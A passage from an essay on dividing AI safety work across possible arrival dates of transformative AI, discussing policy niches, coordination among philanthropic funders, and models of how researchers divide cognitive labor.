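A count of the field's people or money by arrival date would help to settle this, but nobody appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts technical work by research agenda. It uses only public information and mostly covers work that already lends itself to papers, so it would miss much of the quiet policy work that Dickens cares about. It also lists when the leaders of AI companies expect full automation of AI research, but we can't tell from a leader's forecast when the company's safety research would be useful.

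*A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions begin and spread, offers a rough proxy for which dates are neglected. Foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of the events it records in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. This fits Ord's suspicion if foundational work mostly pays off late, though some strategy work pays off quickly. These are also shares of events, and the field has grown so much that 6 percent now could be more work than 67 percent was then.

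So nobody has measured whether any of the three diagnoses is right. To do that, someone would have to ask each organization how useful its present work would be if transformative AI arrived in, say, 2028, 2033 or 2045, and then weight the answers by staff or budget. Asking staff for their own forecasts wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that Ord and Dickens can both be right. One researcher could probably do a first version of the survey in a few months, so it would be a reasonable project for a small actor.

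A newcomer can check whether a single niche is neglected without surveying the whole field. A few emails are enough to find out how many people do a particular job and whether anyone has money to hire another.

### Short dates: briefing policymakers

Researchers have proposed many AI safety rules, but legislators can't support proposals they have never heard of. Dickens therefore recommends talking to policymakers directly about the risk that AI causes human extinction, and lists seven organizations that do so. The Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research and PauseAI US work in the United States, Control AI in Britain and the United States, and Good Ancestors in Australia, while Encode AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute work in the United States and beyond. The total effort is smaller than the number of groups suggests, because some have the equivalent of at most one full-time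 person doing this work. A group with one half-time briefer would triple its staff time for briefings by hiring a full-time one.

A related job is drafting the bill. Policymakers often sponsor legislation that someone else has drafted, and asking a busy office to sponsor a bill is much easier than asking it to write one from scratch. Someone who had worked on AI bills told Dickens that few people do this and that more should. One organization on Dickens's list of drafters, the Center for AI Policy, was already mostly defunct. A small donor could pay a law firm that specializes in legislation to turn one good research proposal into a usable bill, and the lawyers wouldn't need to know much about AI.

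The niche does well on most of the tests. One person is enough to start, and there are innocent explanations for the gap, such as the greater prestige of research. Fit matters more. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book that Dickens cites, found that most factors didn't predict success, but that the number of lobbyists who were former government policymakers was one of the best predictors. A former congressional aide is therefore a much better candidate than a machine-learning graduate worried about AI. The timing is also good, since a new US Congress starts in January and many of its members will be hearing about these risks for the first time.

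The weakness of briefing legislators is that new laws take time. A statute that passes in 2029 is too late if the critical year is 2027, so someone who takes the November forecasts seriously should concentrate on what officials can do under their existing powers. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, says a plan is bad if it needs longer than that or has no fallback if AI takes longer. Briefing remains useful if AI takes longer, because a legislator who understands the problem in 2027 will probably still understand it in 2031.

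Small donors are especially well placed to fund public protests. Dickens's rough calculation favors briefing over protests, but protests are cheap, and even a dozen people can get press coverage. If a large foundation paid for them, public concern might look manufactured, which would not happen if fifty people each gave a few hundred dollars.

### Medium dates: policy in middle powers

Countries such as Britain, Australia and Canada probably can't do much about a system that an American company builds next year. But over three to ten years they can help negotiate a treaty and pass laws that other countries copy. According to Dickens, advocacy has succeeded most in Britain. AI companies want to keep operating there, and other countries could model their rules on Britain's.

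Control AI and Good Ancestors work on this. Dickens names the Global AI Risks Initiative as the one group pushing directly for an international treaty. Several others, including the Future of Life Institute and the Safe AI Forum, work toward one less directly. Dickens sees little political will for a strong treaty now, which is a reason to think of this as work for medium arrival dates.

A newcomer can do more good in a less important area if few enough people work there. Suppose Australian policy deserves a tenth as many people as US policy but has only a thirtieth as many. One more person would then do three times as much good in Australian policy as in US policy. This assumes the person could do either job equally well. In practice, an Australian civil servant would be much more useful in Australian policy, which strengthens the case for working there, while an American would usually be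 less useful there.

Outreach to peace organizations about AI regulation is even more neglected. Many established organizations work for international peace, and Dickens suspects that most of them don't realize how much AI regulation matters to their mission. Dickens knew of nobody trying to tell them. A retired diplomat could test this outreach in a few months by talking to former colleagues, and would lose little if it failed. It may well fail, since Dickens doesn't know which organizations would be most receptive or what evidence would persuade them.

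### Long dates: AI safety in China, and a longer bet

If transformative AI arrives around 2045, China may well be in the lead. A strong Chinese AI safety community would then be extremely valuable, but it would need many years to grow. Dickens names only two groups working on policy or advocacy in China, the AI Governance Exchange and, with some hesitation, the Safe AI Forum, but says there may be Chinese groups that foreigners don't know about.

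Most readers in the West have a good reason to leave this gap unfilled. The Chinese government would distrust foreign advocates, much as the American government would distrust a Chinese philanthropist who funded AI campaigns in Washington. Dickens quotes a warning from 80,000 Hours that being blacklisted is a nearly irreversible setback for an organization. A clumsy newcomer could therefore make things worse, including for the few groups already there.

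A Chinese computer scientist who could supervise safety research at a university in Beijing, or a foreign professor with long-standing collaborators there, could begin to fill the same gap with one student or one visiting fellowship, without setting up a new organization. A donor without those contacts should probably give through people who have them, after asking whether foreign money would make their work harder.

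Human intelligence enhancement is an even longer-term bet. Its supporters hope that people made more intelligent by methods such as selecting or editing embryos would be better able to make AI safe. The idea has some following near the AI safety community. For example, the invitation to the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, held in Berkeley in June, linked to *Broad Timelines*. But a child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey gave about a 60 percent chance that AGI would not exist by 2050, which is a large enough chance to support such a project. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave only about a 10 percent chance to dates that late, and newer forecasts presumably give less.

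The methods also raise serious questions of safety and ethics, which are reasons for caution regardless of dates. A policy analyst has little to offer this work, but a geneticist who already works on reproductive medicine might have a lot, and would need years of retraining to be equally useful in AI policy or machine learning. The long bet could be right for that geneticist even if the forecast makes it a poor choice for almost everyone else.

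## When does relying on other people's hedges become free-riding?

Anyone who specializes in one range of dates relies on other people to prepare for the rest, and usually nobody has reason to complain. If Ann joins a developer's governance team and Ben directs the new doctoral program, each depends on the other's work and both would choose the same arrangement again. By contrast, a free-rider problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines it, arises when a group could produce something good together but each member has an incentive to leave the work to the others. Typically, what you receive depends mainly on what others contribute, contributing your own share burdens you more than it benefits you, and your choice has little effect on anyone else's.

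A funder that gives nothing to long-date work because others have already paid for it is free-riding if it spends the savings on something only it values and the others would rather it had paid a share. If it instead spends the savings on what the others also consider the next priority, it is dividing the work with them.

### Why unselfish people free-ride

Philanthropic funders don't keep the money they save, so two who share the same values and the same forecast have no incentive to free-ride on each other. When one pays for a project, the other moves on to the next project on a list that both would have written. They can still fail to coordinate, as Malin and Jill did over dinner, but neither gains by holding back.

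Funders who disagree about when AI will arrive have an incentive to free-ride. In a hypothetical example, Nina expects AI to arrive early, Lars expects it late, and each has $1,000 to give. Nina's favorite project is emergency planning for the next generation of models, and Lars's is a scholarship fund. Both also value a public database of AI accidents, which would be useful whenever AI arrives. Each values a dollar for their own favorite at 1.5 units, a dollar for the database at 1 and a dollar for the other's favorite at zero.

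| What they fund | Value as Nina sees it | Value as Lars sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Each funds their own favorite | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Both fund the database | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nina funds the database, Lars funds scholarships | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Lars funds the database, Nina funds emergency planning | 2,500 | 1,000 |

Nina and Lars would each get 33 percent more if both funded the database, their common hedge. But whatever Lars does, Nina does 500 units better by her own standard if she funds emergency planning instead, and Lars is in the same position. So neither funds the database. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off.

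The loss from acting separately grows with the number of funders. Suppose a third funder has $1,000, a favorite that the other two consider worthless, and the same opinion of the database. Each funder still gets 1,500 by acting separately. If they put their combined $3,000 into the database, each gets 3,000, a gain of 100 percent. The gain disappears if the funders value their own favorites highly enough. If each valued their favorite at 10 instead of 1.5, pooling would leave them better off only if there were more than ten of them.

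The zeros also overstate most disagreements about dates. Nina would value scholarships at zero only if she were certain that AI will arrive early. Suppose she puts 75 percent on early arrival and Lars puts 75 percent on late arrival. A dollar for either favorite does 2 units of good if AI arrives when its backer expects, and none otherwise. Nina then values emergency planning at 1.5 and scholarships at 0.5. When each funds their own favorite, she counts 1,500 units from her money and 500 from his. That equals the 2,000 they would get from the database, so a deal gains them nothing. If both were 90 percent sure, and still valued their own favorites at 1.5, a deal would gain them 20 percent. People with forecasts as wide as Ord's therefore lose less by funding their own favorites than people who are sure of the date.

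Diminishing returns usually make free-riding partial. If the three projects have the logarithmic returns of the two-date model, weighted by Nina's and Lars's original values of 1.5, 1 and 0, each of them now puts $250 into the database and $750 into their favorite. Both would be better off if each put $400 into the database. They stop at $250 because each counts the other's $250 toward what the database needs, so it ends up with $500 instead of $800. The harm to each is modest, about the same as losing 5 percent of their budget.

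A disagreement about facts can do this even to people with identical aims. In *GiveWell*, a series of blog posts about the charity evaluator, Ben Hoffman quotes a story about two village doctors. One is more than 99 percent sure that an epidemic is malaria, and the other is just as sure that it is bird flu. Each can choose either 5,000 doses for the disease they believe in or 10,000 doses for the other. Each takes the 5,000, so the village gets 5,000 useful doses. If each had taken the drug they thought worthless, the village would have got 10,000 useful doses, whoever was right.

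The doctors could compare test results first, just as Cara and Dev could compare their evidence about dates. It is worse if people pay to change each other's minds instead. If Nina funds a campaign to persuade researchers of short dates and Lars funds one to win them back, the campaigns may cancel out, and Nina and Lars would both have done better to fund the database.

### Waiting for the other donor

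Two funders who like the same project are also each tempted to let the other pay for it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, called this the giver's dilemma. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they will give their own money to something else, so both have reason to keep quiet and wait.

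Suppose a new doctoral center for long-date problems needs $10 million, and two funders each think it would do 20 units of good. Each funder also has a second choice that costs $10 million, which it thinks would do 12 units of good but the other funder thinks would do none.

| Who pays for the center | Value to the first funder | Value to the second funder |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 12 |
| The first funder | 20 | 32 |
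| The second funder | 32 | 20 |
| Half each | 26 | 26 |

Either funder would pay for the whole center rather than lose it, and each knows the other would too, so each can hold out in the hope that the other pays. Meanwhile, the center may miss a year's intake of students. If the funders had the same second choice, there would be no dilemma, because each would count 32 units no matter who paid for the center. One reader of the post, Michelle Hutchinson, suggested that Alice and Bob look for the next best cause together, since they might find a better one by pooling their information than either would alone.

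GiveWell's own answer was for both donors to be honest and pay half each. It had just faced a harder case, in which a donor told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had subtracted the donor's gift from what it asked others to give, SCI would have raised $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million. The donor's $1 million therefore added only $500,000 to what SCI raised, but the donor agreed that this was fair.

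Large funders don't always wait to spend. Coefficient Giving, for example, sped up its spending on global health. A funder can fairly pay the early costs and leave later ones to new funders it already knows about, provided that they arrive.

### Funging and splitting

A large funder can't negotiate with every small donor. GiveWell had to advise Good Ventures on how to respond to the many individuals who gave to the same charities, and its *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies. The table applies these policies to the $10 million doctoral center, with one large funder and an individual who gives $100,000.

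| Policy | What the large funder does | What the $100,000 gift changes |
|---|---|---|
| Funging | Waits, then fills whatever gap remains | The center gets nothing extra, and the funder saves $100,000 |
| Matching | Adds a dollar for each dollar others give | The center gets $200,000 more |
| Splitting | Pays a fixed share, such as half, whatever others do | The center gets $100,000 more |

Funging ensures that the center opens, but the individual has in effect paid for the funder's next grant. Someone who gave to the center as a bet on late arrival may have funded emergency planning instead. A donor who shares all the funder's views has no reason to mind. Other donors will eventually notice and stop giving, though the economist S. Nageeb Ali thought this might take a couple of years, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). Matching encourages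 individuals to give, but it lets them decide how much the large funder spends on the center. Splitting lets each gift have its full effect, but the center may raise $5 million and never open.

GiveWell chose splitting. It advised Good Ventures to fund the most valuable opportunities in full, at $24.9 million, and generally to cover half of the other funding gaps that met its funding standard and suited individual donors, for a total of about $44.4 million. Good Ventures dropped this policy in 2016 and now sets a budget that doesn't depend on the size of the charities' gaps.

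Hoffman objected that GiveWell had assumed, without checking, that other donors would shirk. Because the situation repeats every year, a funder can start by paying in full, ask donors about their plans, and toughen its policy only if they stop giving. Hoffman also thought half was much too small a share for Good Ventures. It was drawing on about $10 billion, so giving away 5 percent a year would come to $500 million, while other donors gave GiveWell's charities about $40 million in 2015. In proportion to these amounts, Good Ventures should have paid about 93 percent. Hoffman expected that share to fall somewhat but stay well above 80 percent.

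Karnofsky replied in the comments on *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman's summary of the series, that GiveWell had tried to approximate the deal it would have reached with individual donors if it could have talked to them all. He expected their giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. He thought half was a plausible long-run share, and visibly arbitrary enough that nobody would suspect GiveWell of tailoring it to what individuals were likely to give. If full funding had driven other donors away, that would also have been hard to undo.

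The two rules divide the cost of the doctoral center very differently. If Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both wanted it, an equal split would take $5 million from each, a sixth of what the smaller fund expects to give this year. If they split the cost in proportion to their expected giving, Coefficient would pay about $9.7 million and the smaller fund about $0.3 million. Hoffman's rule seems fairer here, because Karnofsky's main reason for asking less of the large funder was that the others would grow, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give slightly less this year than last. Full or nearly full funding also frees small donors to look for projects that the large funder hasn't noticed, but it leaves the center dependent on one source of money.

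Ali suggested a compromise in which the large funder pays half at first, waits to see what others give, and then covers part of what is left. If others gave the center $3 million after the funder's first $5 million, the funder could add half of the remaining $2 million. An individual's $100,000 gift would then reduce the funder's second payment by $50,000, so it would add $50,000 to the center's total.

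### When the gap is still there next year

Splitting avoids funging entirely within a single year, as GiveWell believed, but many funding gaps last longer. Suppose the center could open later just as well, and each year the large funder pays half of the remaining gap. A $100,000 gift makes next year's gap $100,000 smaller, so the funder gives $50,000 less that year, $25,000 less the year after, and $12,500 less the year after that. After those three years, the center has only $12,500 more than it would have had without the gift.

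In practice, part of an unfilled gap disappears each year. For example, the professor who would have run the center might take another job. If a fraction *d* of the unfilled gap disappears every year, the share of the gift that makes a lasting difference is:

*share that counts = 2d / (1 + d)*

If 10 percent of the gap disappears each year, 18 percent of the gift counts. That share rises to 40 percent if 25 percent of the gap disappears each year, and to 67 percent if half does.

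Small gifts are therefore more exposed to funging when they go to long-date projects than to short-date ones. A plan to test a model before its release in March is useless in April, so a large funder can't fill the gap later and nearly the whole gift counts. A scholarship fund can still be funded later, and a large funder may well do so. The exception is a gift that helps a young organization grow, because the organization will then need more money and the large funder may end up giving it more than it otherwise would have. An individual who wants to support long-date work should look for projects that can't start without the money, or ask the largest likely funder what it would do if the gap stayed open.

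GiveWell has since become more open about this. It told donors that gifts to its fund for top charities were likely to free up money in a more flexible fund, so their gift's effect might come later and through a different grant.

### The private cost of an unpopular bet

People who agree completely about AI may still free-ride on each other if they care about their own careers. Suppose two researchers agree that one of them should spend the next ten years on problems that matter mainly if transformative AI arrives late. Whoever does so may get fewer job offers and will have to keep explaining the choice to colleagues who expect it sooner. If those colleagues are right, the work will have been for nothing. Both researchers may want the work done, but each may hope the other volunteers.

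This problem gets harder to solve as a group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example, from around 1740, of two neighbors who own a meadow together. They can easily agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he backs out. A thousand owners could hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Similarly, everyone in a research group of three notices when the only person working on late arrival leaves, but in a large field each person can suppose that somebody is still doing that work.

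Funders also bear private burdens. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, observes that some grants take more staff time than others and that a foundation's decisions reflect on everyone who works there. He was comfortable making large unconventional bets, but would not have been comfortable making only those. A foundation gains at a smaller funder's expense when it privately welcomes an unfashionable program but leaves the smaller funder to pay for it and defend it in public.

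People who rely on others to make an unpopular bet can help pay for it. If a job focused on long timelines pays $30,000 a year less than the holder could earn elsewhere, a funder who wants it filled can pay the difference. A funder could also promise a year's salary for retraining if the program closes. People who work on short timelines make sacrifices too, so an employer who persuades a student to leave a doctorate for an urgent job might reasonably pay for the student to finish it later.

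### Counting the same hedge twice

Two actors can rely on the same hedge without knowing about each other. Suppose two funders with $30 million each want the field to spend 60 percent of its money on short dates and 40 percent on long ones. The first sees that a third funder spends $20 million on long dates, so it puts all of its own money into short dates to reach that split. The second does the same. Together the three spend $60 million on short dates and $20 million on long ones, a 75/25 split. They would have to move $12 million from short dates to long ones to reach 60/40.

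Neither funder meant to leave the cost to others. Both counted the third funder's long-date spending but not each other's short-date spending. The mistake came from missing information rather than conflicting interests, so this is a coordination problem in the encyclopedia's terms. But long dates get just as little money as if both funders had shirked, and the mistake is easy to make because it lets each funder do what it already preferred.

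The third party is often the largest funder in the field. Hoffman knew of several people who had held back from investigating a possible grant because they worried about interfering with the work of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Others were tempted to defer to it because its scope seemed to be "everything". But a funder may be doing little about a subject its mission covers. Last year, Open Philanthropy told outside donors that more money for known AI safety projects would still be very useful. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate risks as to AI safety.

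The third party's plans can also change, as Coefficient's did when its staff came to expect AI sooner. A small funder that bet on AI arriving soon because Coefficient was funding work for a later arrival should check whether Coefficient still is. It should ask how much Coefficient plans to spend on that work, for how many years, and whether other funders are also relying on Coefficient to fund it.

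### What donors can do about it

Publishing plans would help reduce double counting, especially if funders sorted them by arrival date for transformative AI. Hoffman asked Open Philanthropy to list the investigations it had planned, begun or abandoned, along with the areas it had rejected because something other than money was limiting them. A funder could add a rough range of arrival dates to each entry.

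Frequent updates on how much a project has raised would bring back the giver's dilemma, because donors could watch the total and wait. For this reason, GiveWell decided in 2014 not to post them and planned to make an announcement only when a charity was sure to raise as much as it could use well. Good Ventures announced its own grants before the giving season began. Commitments also need to last long enough for others to plan around them. Karnofsky proposed reviewing the division of money between causes about once a year and making cuts gradually. That would give smaller funders time to step in if a large one stopped betting on later arrival dates, but it would also slow a large funder's response to a forecast that changed as suddenly as the one in November.

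Shared funds can split the cost of a project directly. Oliver Habryka launched a platform this year on which funders and the evaluators they trust rank projects. Under the rules in its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one funder is giving $9 million and another $1 million, and both want the doctoral center to receive $2 million, they pay $1.8 million and $200,000. This is close to Hoffman's idea of a fair share, and neither funder has to guess what the other will do. The platform normally charges 5 percent on top of each grant.

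But a funder who expects others to pay for the center might still rank it lower than it deserves. The platform is also still small. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, by one of the platform's evaluators, puts the expected size of the first round at about $20 million, roughly 1 percent of what the field's main grantmakers expect to give this year. Only people giving away at least $100,000 this year could join as funders.

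With a funding threshold, neither of two funders risks paying for half a center that never opens. Each promises $5 million but owes it only if the other promises the same. This works well for two funders because, like Hume's two neighbors draining a meadow, each knows the project will fail without its contribution. If 200 donors gave $50,000 each, any of them could hope that someone else would make the last pledge. Collecting pledges also takes time, which a project betting on early transformative AI may not have.

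The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses matching instead. It introduced matching pledges last year, partly to make the organizations it supports less dependent on it, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Applicants choose the matching rate. At a rate of 2 to 1, an organization that raises $50,000 from others can receive up to $100,000 in matching money. When comparing applications, the fund gives extra weight to applicants who accept a pledge in place of some of an ordinary grant.

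Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, gifts can count toward the match even if the donors had already planned them or had never heard of the pledge, so some of the matched money would have come anyway. A bigger problem is that a project few other donors like will struggle to raise the money it needs to claim the match. Matching therefore helps least with neglected arrival dates, where the field most needs a hedge. Applicants can reduce this risk by asking for part of the money as an ordinary grant.

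People with different forecasts can also trade. Nina and Lars could fund the database together, paying in installments so that either can stop if the other does. They could also make use of their disagreement. Suppose Nina gives a 75 percent chance to AI arriving before 2030 and Lars gives it 25 percent. Lars gives $1,000 to emergency planning now, and Nina promises to give $2,000 to scholarships in January 2030 if AI hasn't arrived. Nina expects this to cost her $500 on average. Lars expects the scholarships to receive $1,500 on average, compared with about $1,225 if he invested his $1,000 at 7 percent a year for three years. If AI arrives first, the scholarships get nothing, but they would have come too late anyway.

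Lars and Nina would need to agree in advance on what counts as arrival. Lars would also have to trust that Nina will have the money in 2030, but someone who expects AI to arrive before then has little reason to save. She could set $2,000 aside now as a guarantee, but then she could spend it on emergency planning herself, so the trade suits people who will have a steady income later but little to give today. Donors in different countries sometimes offer to swap gifts so that both can claim a tax deduction, and they can exchange receipts within weeks, whereas Lars would have to wait three years for his.

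## Would researchers spread out across dates without being told to?

Funders can agree on who will pay for what, but nobody assigns researchers to arrival dates, so the field's mix of work depends mostly on which jobs they take. Suppose 100 researchers all give long dates a 60 percent chance and short dates a 40 percent chance, and think a unit of work would do equal good in either case. If each works on the likelier case, all 100 work on long dates and nobody prepares for the 40 percent chance of short ones.

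Philosophers of science have modeled a very similar problem since 1990. They ask whether a community of scientists will try enough different research methods when its members choose for themselves.

### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. In this story only model-building could have succeeded, so the chemists still have not found the structure.

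Kitcher then asked how a ruler with full control over the chemists would divide them. In one version of the model, a method that n people use has this chance of success:

*chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))*

Here p is the chance the method would have with unlimited people, e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The chance rises fast at first and then levels off just below p. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both work. That fits arrival dates, which exclude each other, better than it fits chemistry. With N people in total, the best number to put on the first method is:

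*n(first) = (kN + ln p(first) − ln p(second)) / 2k*

For the 100 researchers, let p be 0.6 for long dates and 0.4 for short ones. Let k be 0.05, which means that every 14 extra people halve the remaining distance to p. The best split is then 54 people on long dates and 46 on short ones. It gives the field a 92 percent chance of being ready when AI arrives, compared with just under 60 percent if everyone works on long dates. (The logarithmic curve in the two-date model puts the best split at 60/40 instead, because its returns diminish more slowly.)

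A small community has less reason to split its people across dates. Under the formula, splitting is better only if ln p(first) − ln p(second) is less than kN. With the same numbers, a community of eight should put everyone on later dates.

A chemist who believes in X-rays could still choose to build models. Kitcher thought this made little sense for someone who only wants to hold true beliefs, since working from a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. He thought it was reasonable for scientists who want the whole community to succeed and accept that somebody has to pursue the less likely option. He called such scientists "altruistically rational" and doubted that real ones come close to the ideal. The newcomer in the two-date model, who goes wherever one more person adds most, is an altruist of this kind. The ideal may be less far-fetched in AI safety than in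 chemistry, since many people join the field because they want to do good.

### A share of the prize

Kitcher's surprising result is that selfish chemists may manage without altruism. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. A chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Crowding reduces that chance, so some chemists leave the popular method. If extra people help quickly enough, the community settles near this point:

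*n(first) = N × p(first) / (p(first) + p(second))*

The formula puts 60 of the 100 researchers on long dates. It is slightly off when k is 0.05, and the researchers stop switching at 63 on long dates and 37 on short ones. The field then has a 91 percent chance of being ready, about one percentage point below the best possible. Researchers who care only about the prize do far better as a group than researchers who all follow the evidence.

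The priority rule in science works much like this prize. The first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way to divide effort among research programs. It is especially suitable where a second success adds little, as with finding the structure of a molecule. Scientists who want credit weigh a program's chance of success against their own chance of being first, so more of them, but not all, join the more promising program.

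Self-interest fails to spread researchers out when a project needs many people before it achieves much. In another version of Kitcher's model, the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as people join. Suppose that 30 people are enough to reach the full chance of success, which is 0.6 for long dates and 0.4 for short ones, and that all 100 researchers currently work on long dates. Each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. Anyone who switches to short dates alone has only a 0.13 percent chance, so nobody switches, even though the field has enough people to cover both. If six people switch together, each has almost a 0.7 percent chance.

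Kitcher therefore saw some use in laboratory directors who can take their whole group with them when they change direction. An AI safety organization could do the same.

### What each researcher would have to know

These results assume that scientists know how many people work on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens when scientists don't know this in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). In their simulation, 500 scientists stood at scattered points on a 35-by-35-unit surface, where greater distance meant harder communication. The scientists chose between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist joined the project they seemed to add the most to.

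When all the scientists could see one another, which required a range of about 24 units, they divided themselves well between the two projects. With a range of 12 units or less, most of them chose the easier project. Below 7 units, none worked on the harder one. Scientists who couldn't see how many others had joined the easier project overestimated what they would add to it.

In another set of simulations, all the scientists knew what the others were working on but disagreed about how easy the projects were, though their estimates were right on average. Between 1 and 7 percent of them ended up on the wrong project as the disagreement grew, and almost 12 percent did when one project was much easier than the other. These errors are fairly small, so ignorance of what others are doing was the more serious problem. The priority rule could make matters worse. Strevens liked it partly because it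 draws more people to the project most likely to succeed, but Muldoon and Weisberg found that poorly informed scientists already crowd into that project.

Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that researchers could treat the colleagues they know as a sample of the field, because people mostly know others who do similar work, and because a scientist in these models needs to know actual numbers, not just proportions. The second problem doesn't arise in the two-date model. A newcomer there compares 0.4/x(short) with 0.6/x(long), and which is larger depends only on the ratio of the two groups' sizes.

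Researchers can still misjudge how the field is divided if they assume their colleagues are typical. Suppose the field is well balanced, with 40 people working on short dates and 60 on long ones, but 14 of one researcher's 20 closest colleagues work on short dates. To that researcher, short dates look badly overcrowded, so he or she moves to long ones. Someone surrounded by long-date colleagues may make the opposite mistake. The two moves leave the field's balance unchanged, but both people have given up experience without any benefit to the field.

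### Fifty newcomers at once

Good information isn't enough if everyone acts on it at the same moment. Suppose the field has 45 people on short dates and 55 on long ones, the correct weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and 50 newcomers are about to join. Of the resulting 150 people, 60 should be on short dates and 90 on long ones, so 15 newcomers should choose short dates and 35 long ones.

Each newcomer chooses by looking at the present field, where one more person adds 0.4/45, or 0.0089, on short dates and 0.6/55, or 0.0109, on long ones. All 50 therefore choose long dates, and the field ends up with 45 people on short dates and 105 on long ones. The table compares this outcome with other choices the newcomers could make. Its last column gives the number of people who would achieve as much if they were divided perfectly between short and long dates.

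| What the 50 newcomers do | Short / long | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 15 choose short dates and 35 long ones | 60 / 90 | 150 |
| All choose long dates | 45 / 105 | 146.7 |
| Each draws lots, with a 70 percent chance of long dates | about 60 / 90 | 149.9 |
| Each spends 40 percent of the week on short dates, at no cost | 65 / 85 | 149.7 |
| The same, but dividing the week wastes a tenth of it | 63 / 82 | 144.6 |

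The overshoot wastes the work of about three people. Personal hedging would avoid most of that loss if dividing the week wasted no time, but if it wastes a tenth of everyone's time, hedging wastes more work than the overshoot. Drawing lots works best among people who can't consult each other. A newcomer torn between two good offers could reasonably draw lots.

The problem would also disappear if the newcomers arrived one at a time and each saw what the last one did. The first 13 would choose long dates. By then the two dates would be about equally attractive, and of the other 37, 15 would choose short dates and 22 long ones.

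Delays make overshooting worse. If another 50 people look at the field when 45 people work on short dates and 105 on long ones, they will all choose short dates, which makes the split 95 and 105 when it should be 80 and 120. Students who start a doctorate because long dates look neglected will not fill the gap until they graduate, and until then later students may see the same gap and start doctorates to fill it too. A program that announces how many students it has already admitted for each range of dates would help more than one that only announces a shortage.

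### Followers and mavericks

Perhaps the field needs more people who like to avoid the crowd. A well-known simulation in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) seemed to support this. It represents a research topic as a landscape of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach to the topic, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Two hills rise from a flat plain, and the simulated scientists don't know where the hills are.

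Some of the simulated scientists, called "controls", ignored everyone else. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already explored with success, and "mavericks" avoided explored squares. A group of 400 mavericks explored 90 percent of the two hills in 200 rounds, while 400 followers explored only 17 percent in 1,000 rounds. Adding 10 mavericks to 100 followers raised the share explored from 7 to 15 percent, apparently because the mavericks led followers to new areas.

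Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson then examined the program's code in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). At one point, the code tested whether a neighboring square was at least as high as the current one, when it should have tested whether it was higher. As a result, an isolated follower on the flat plain moved back and forth between the same two squares forever. A similar error made the controls stand still on the plain 98 percent of the time.

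With the code corrected, 200 controls, who paid no attention to each other, explored 84 percent of the hills in 200 rounds, compared with 51 percent for mavericks and 29 percent for followers. Adding mavericks no longer helped the followers. Alexander and colleagues also tried more complicated landscapes and found that whether scientists gain by learning from each other depends on the shape of the landscape, which real scientists don't know.

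Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, changed the rules for how scientists move and got yet another result. In that model, a group does benefit from mixing explorers with people who develop existing work, as long as the scientists can change topics fairly easily and know something about work unlike their own. Because the results depend so much on the rules, the simulations are weak evidence for recruiting mavericks to AI safety.

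Choosing among arrival dates is also simpler than searching an unknown landscape, because everyone can list the options. If newcomers to the two-date model always join the smaller group, they bring the field to 50/50. The best split is 40/60, but an even split loses only about 2 percent of the field's effort. Joining the smaller group is therefore a decent rule of thumb when both options deserve serious effort. The rule would work terribly with a third option that deserved 1 percent of the people, because newcomers would keep joining it until it had a third of them.

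### When everyone hears the same results

Communication helps researchers see gaps, but it can also lead them all to abandon an idea too early. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes the philosopher Kevin Zollman's simulations of this problem. In them, scientists choose between two hypotheses, such as whether acid or bacteria cause stomach ulcers. They run experiments with noisy results and also learn the results of colleagues they are connected to. In some groups of ten, the scientists form a ring and hear only from their two neighbors, while in others everyone hears from everyone.

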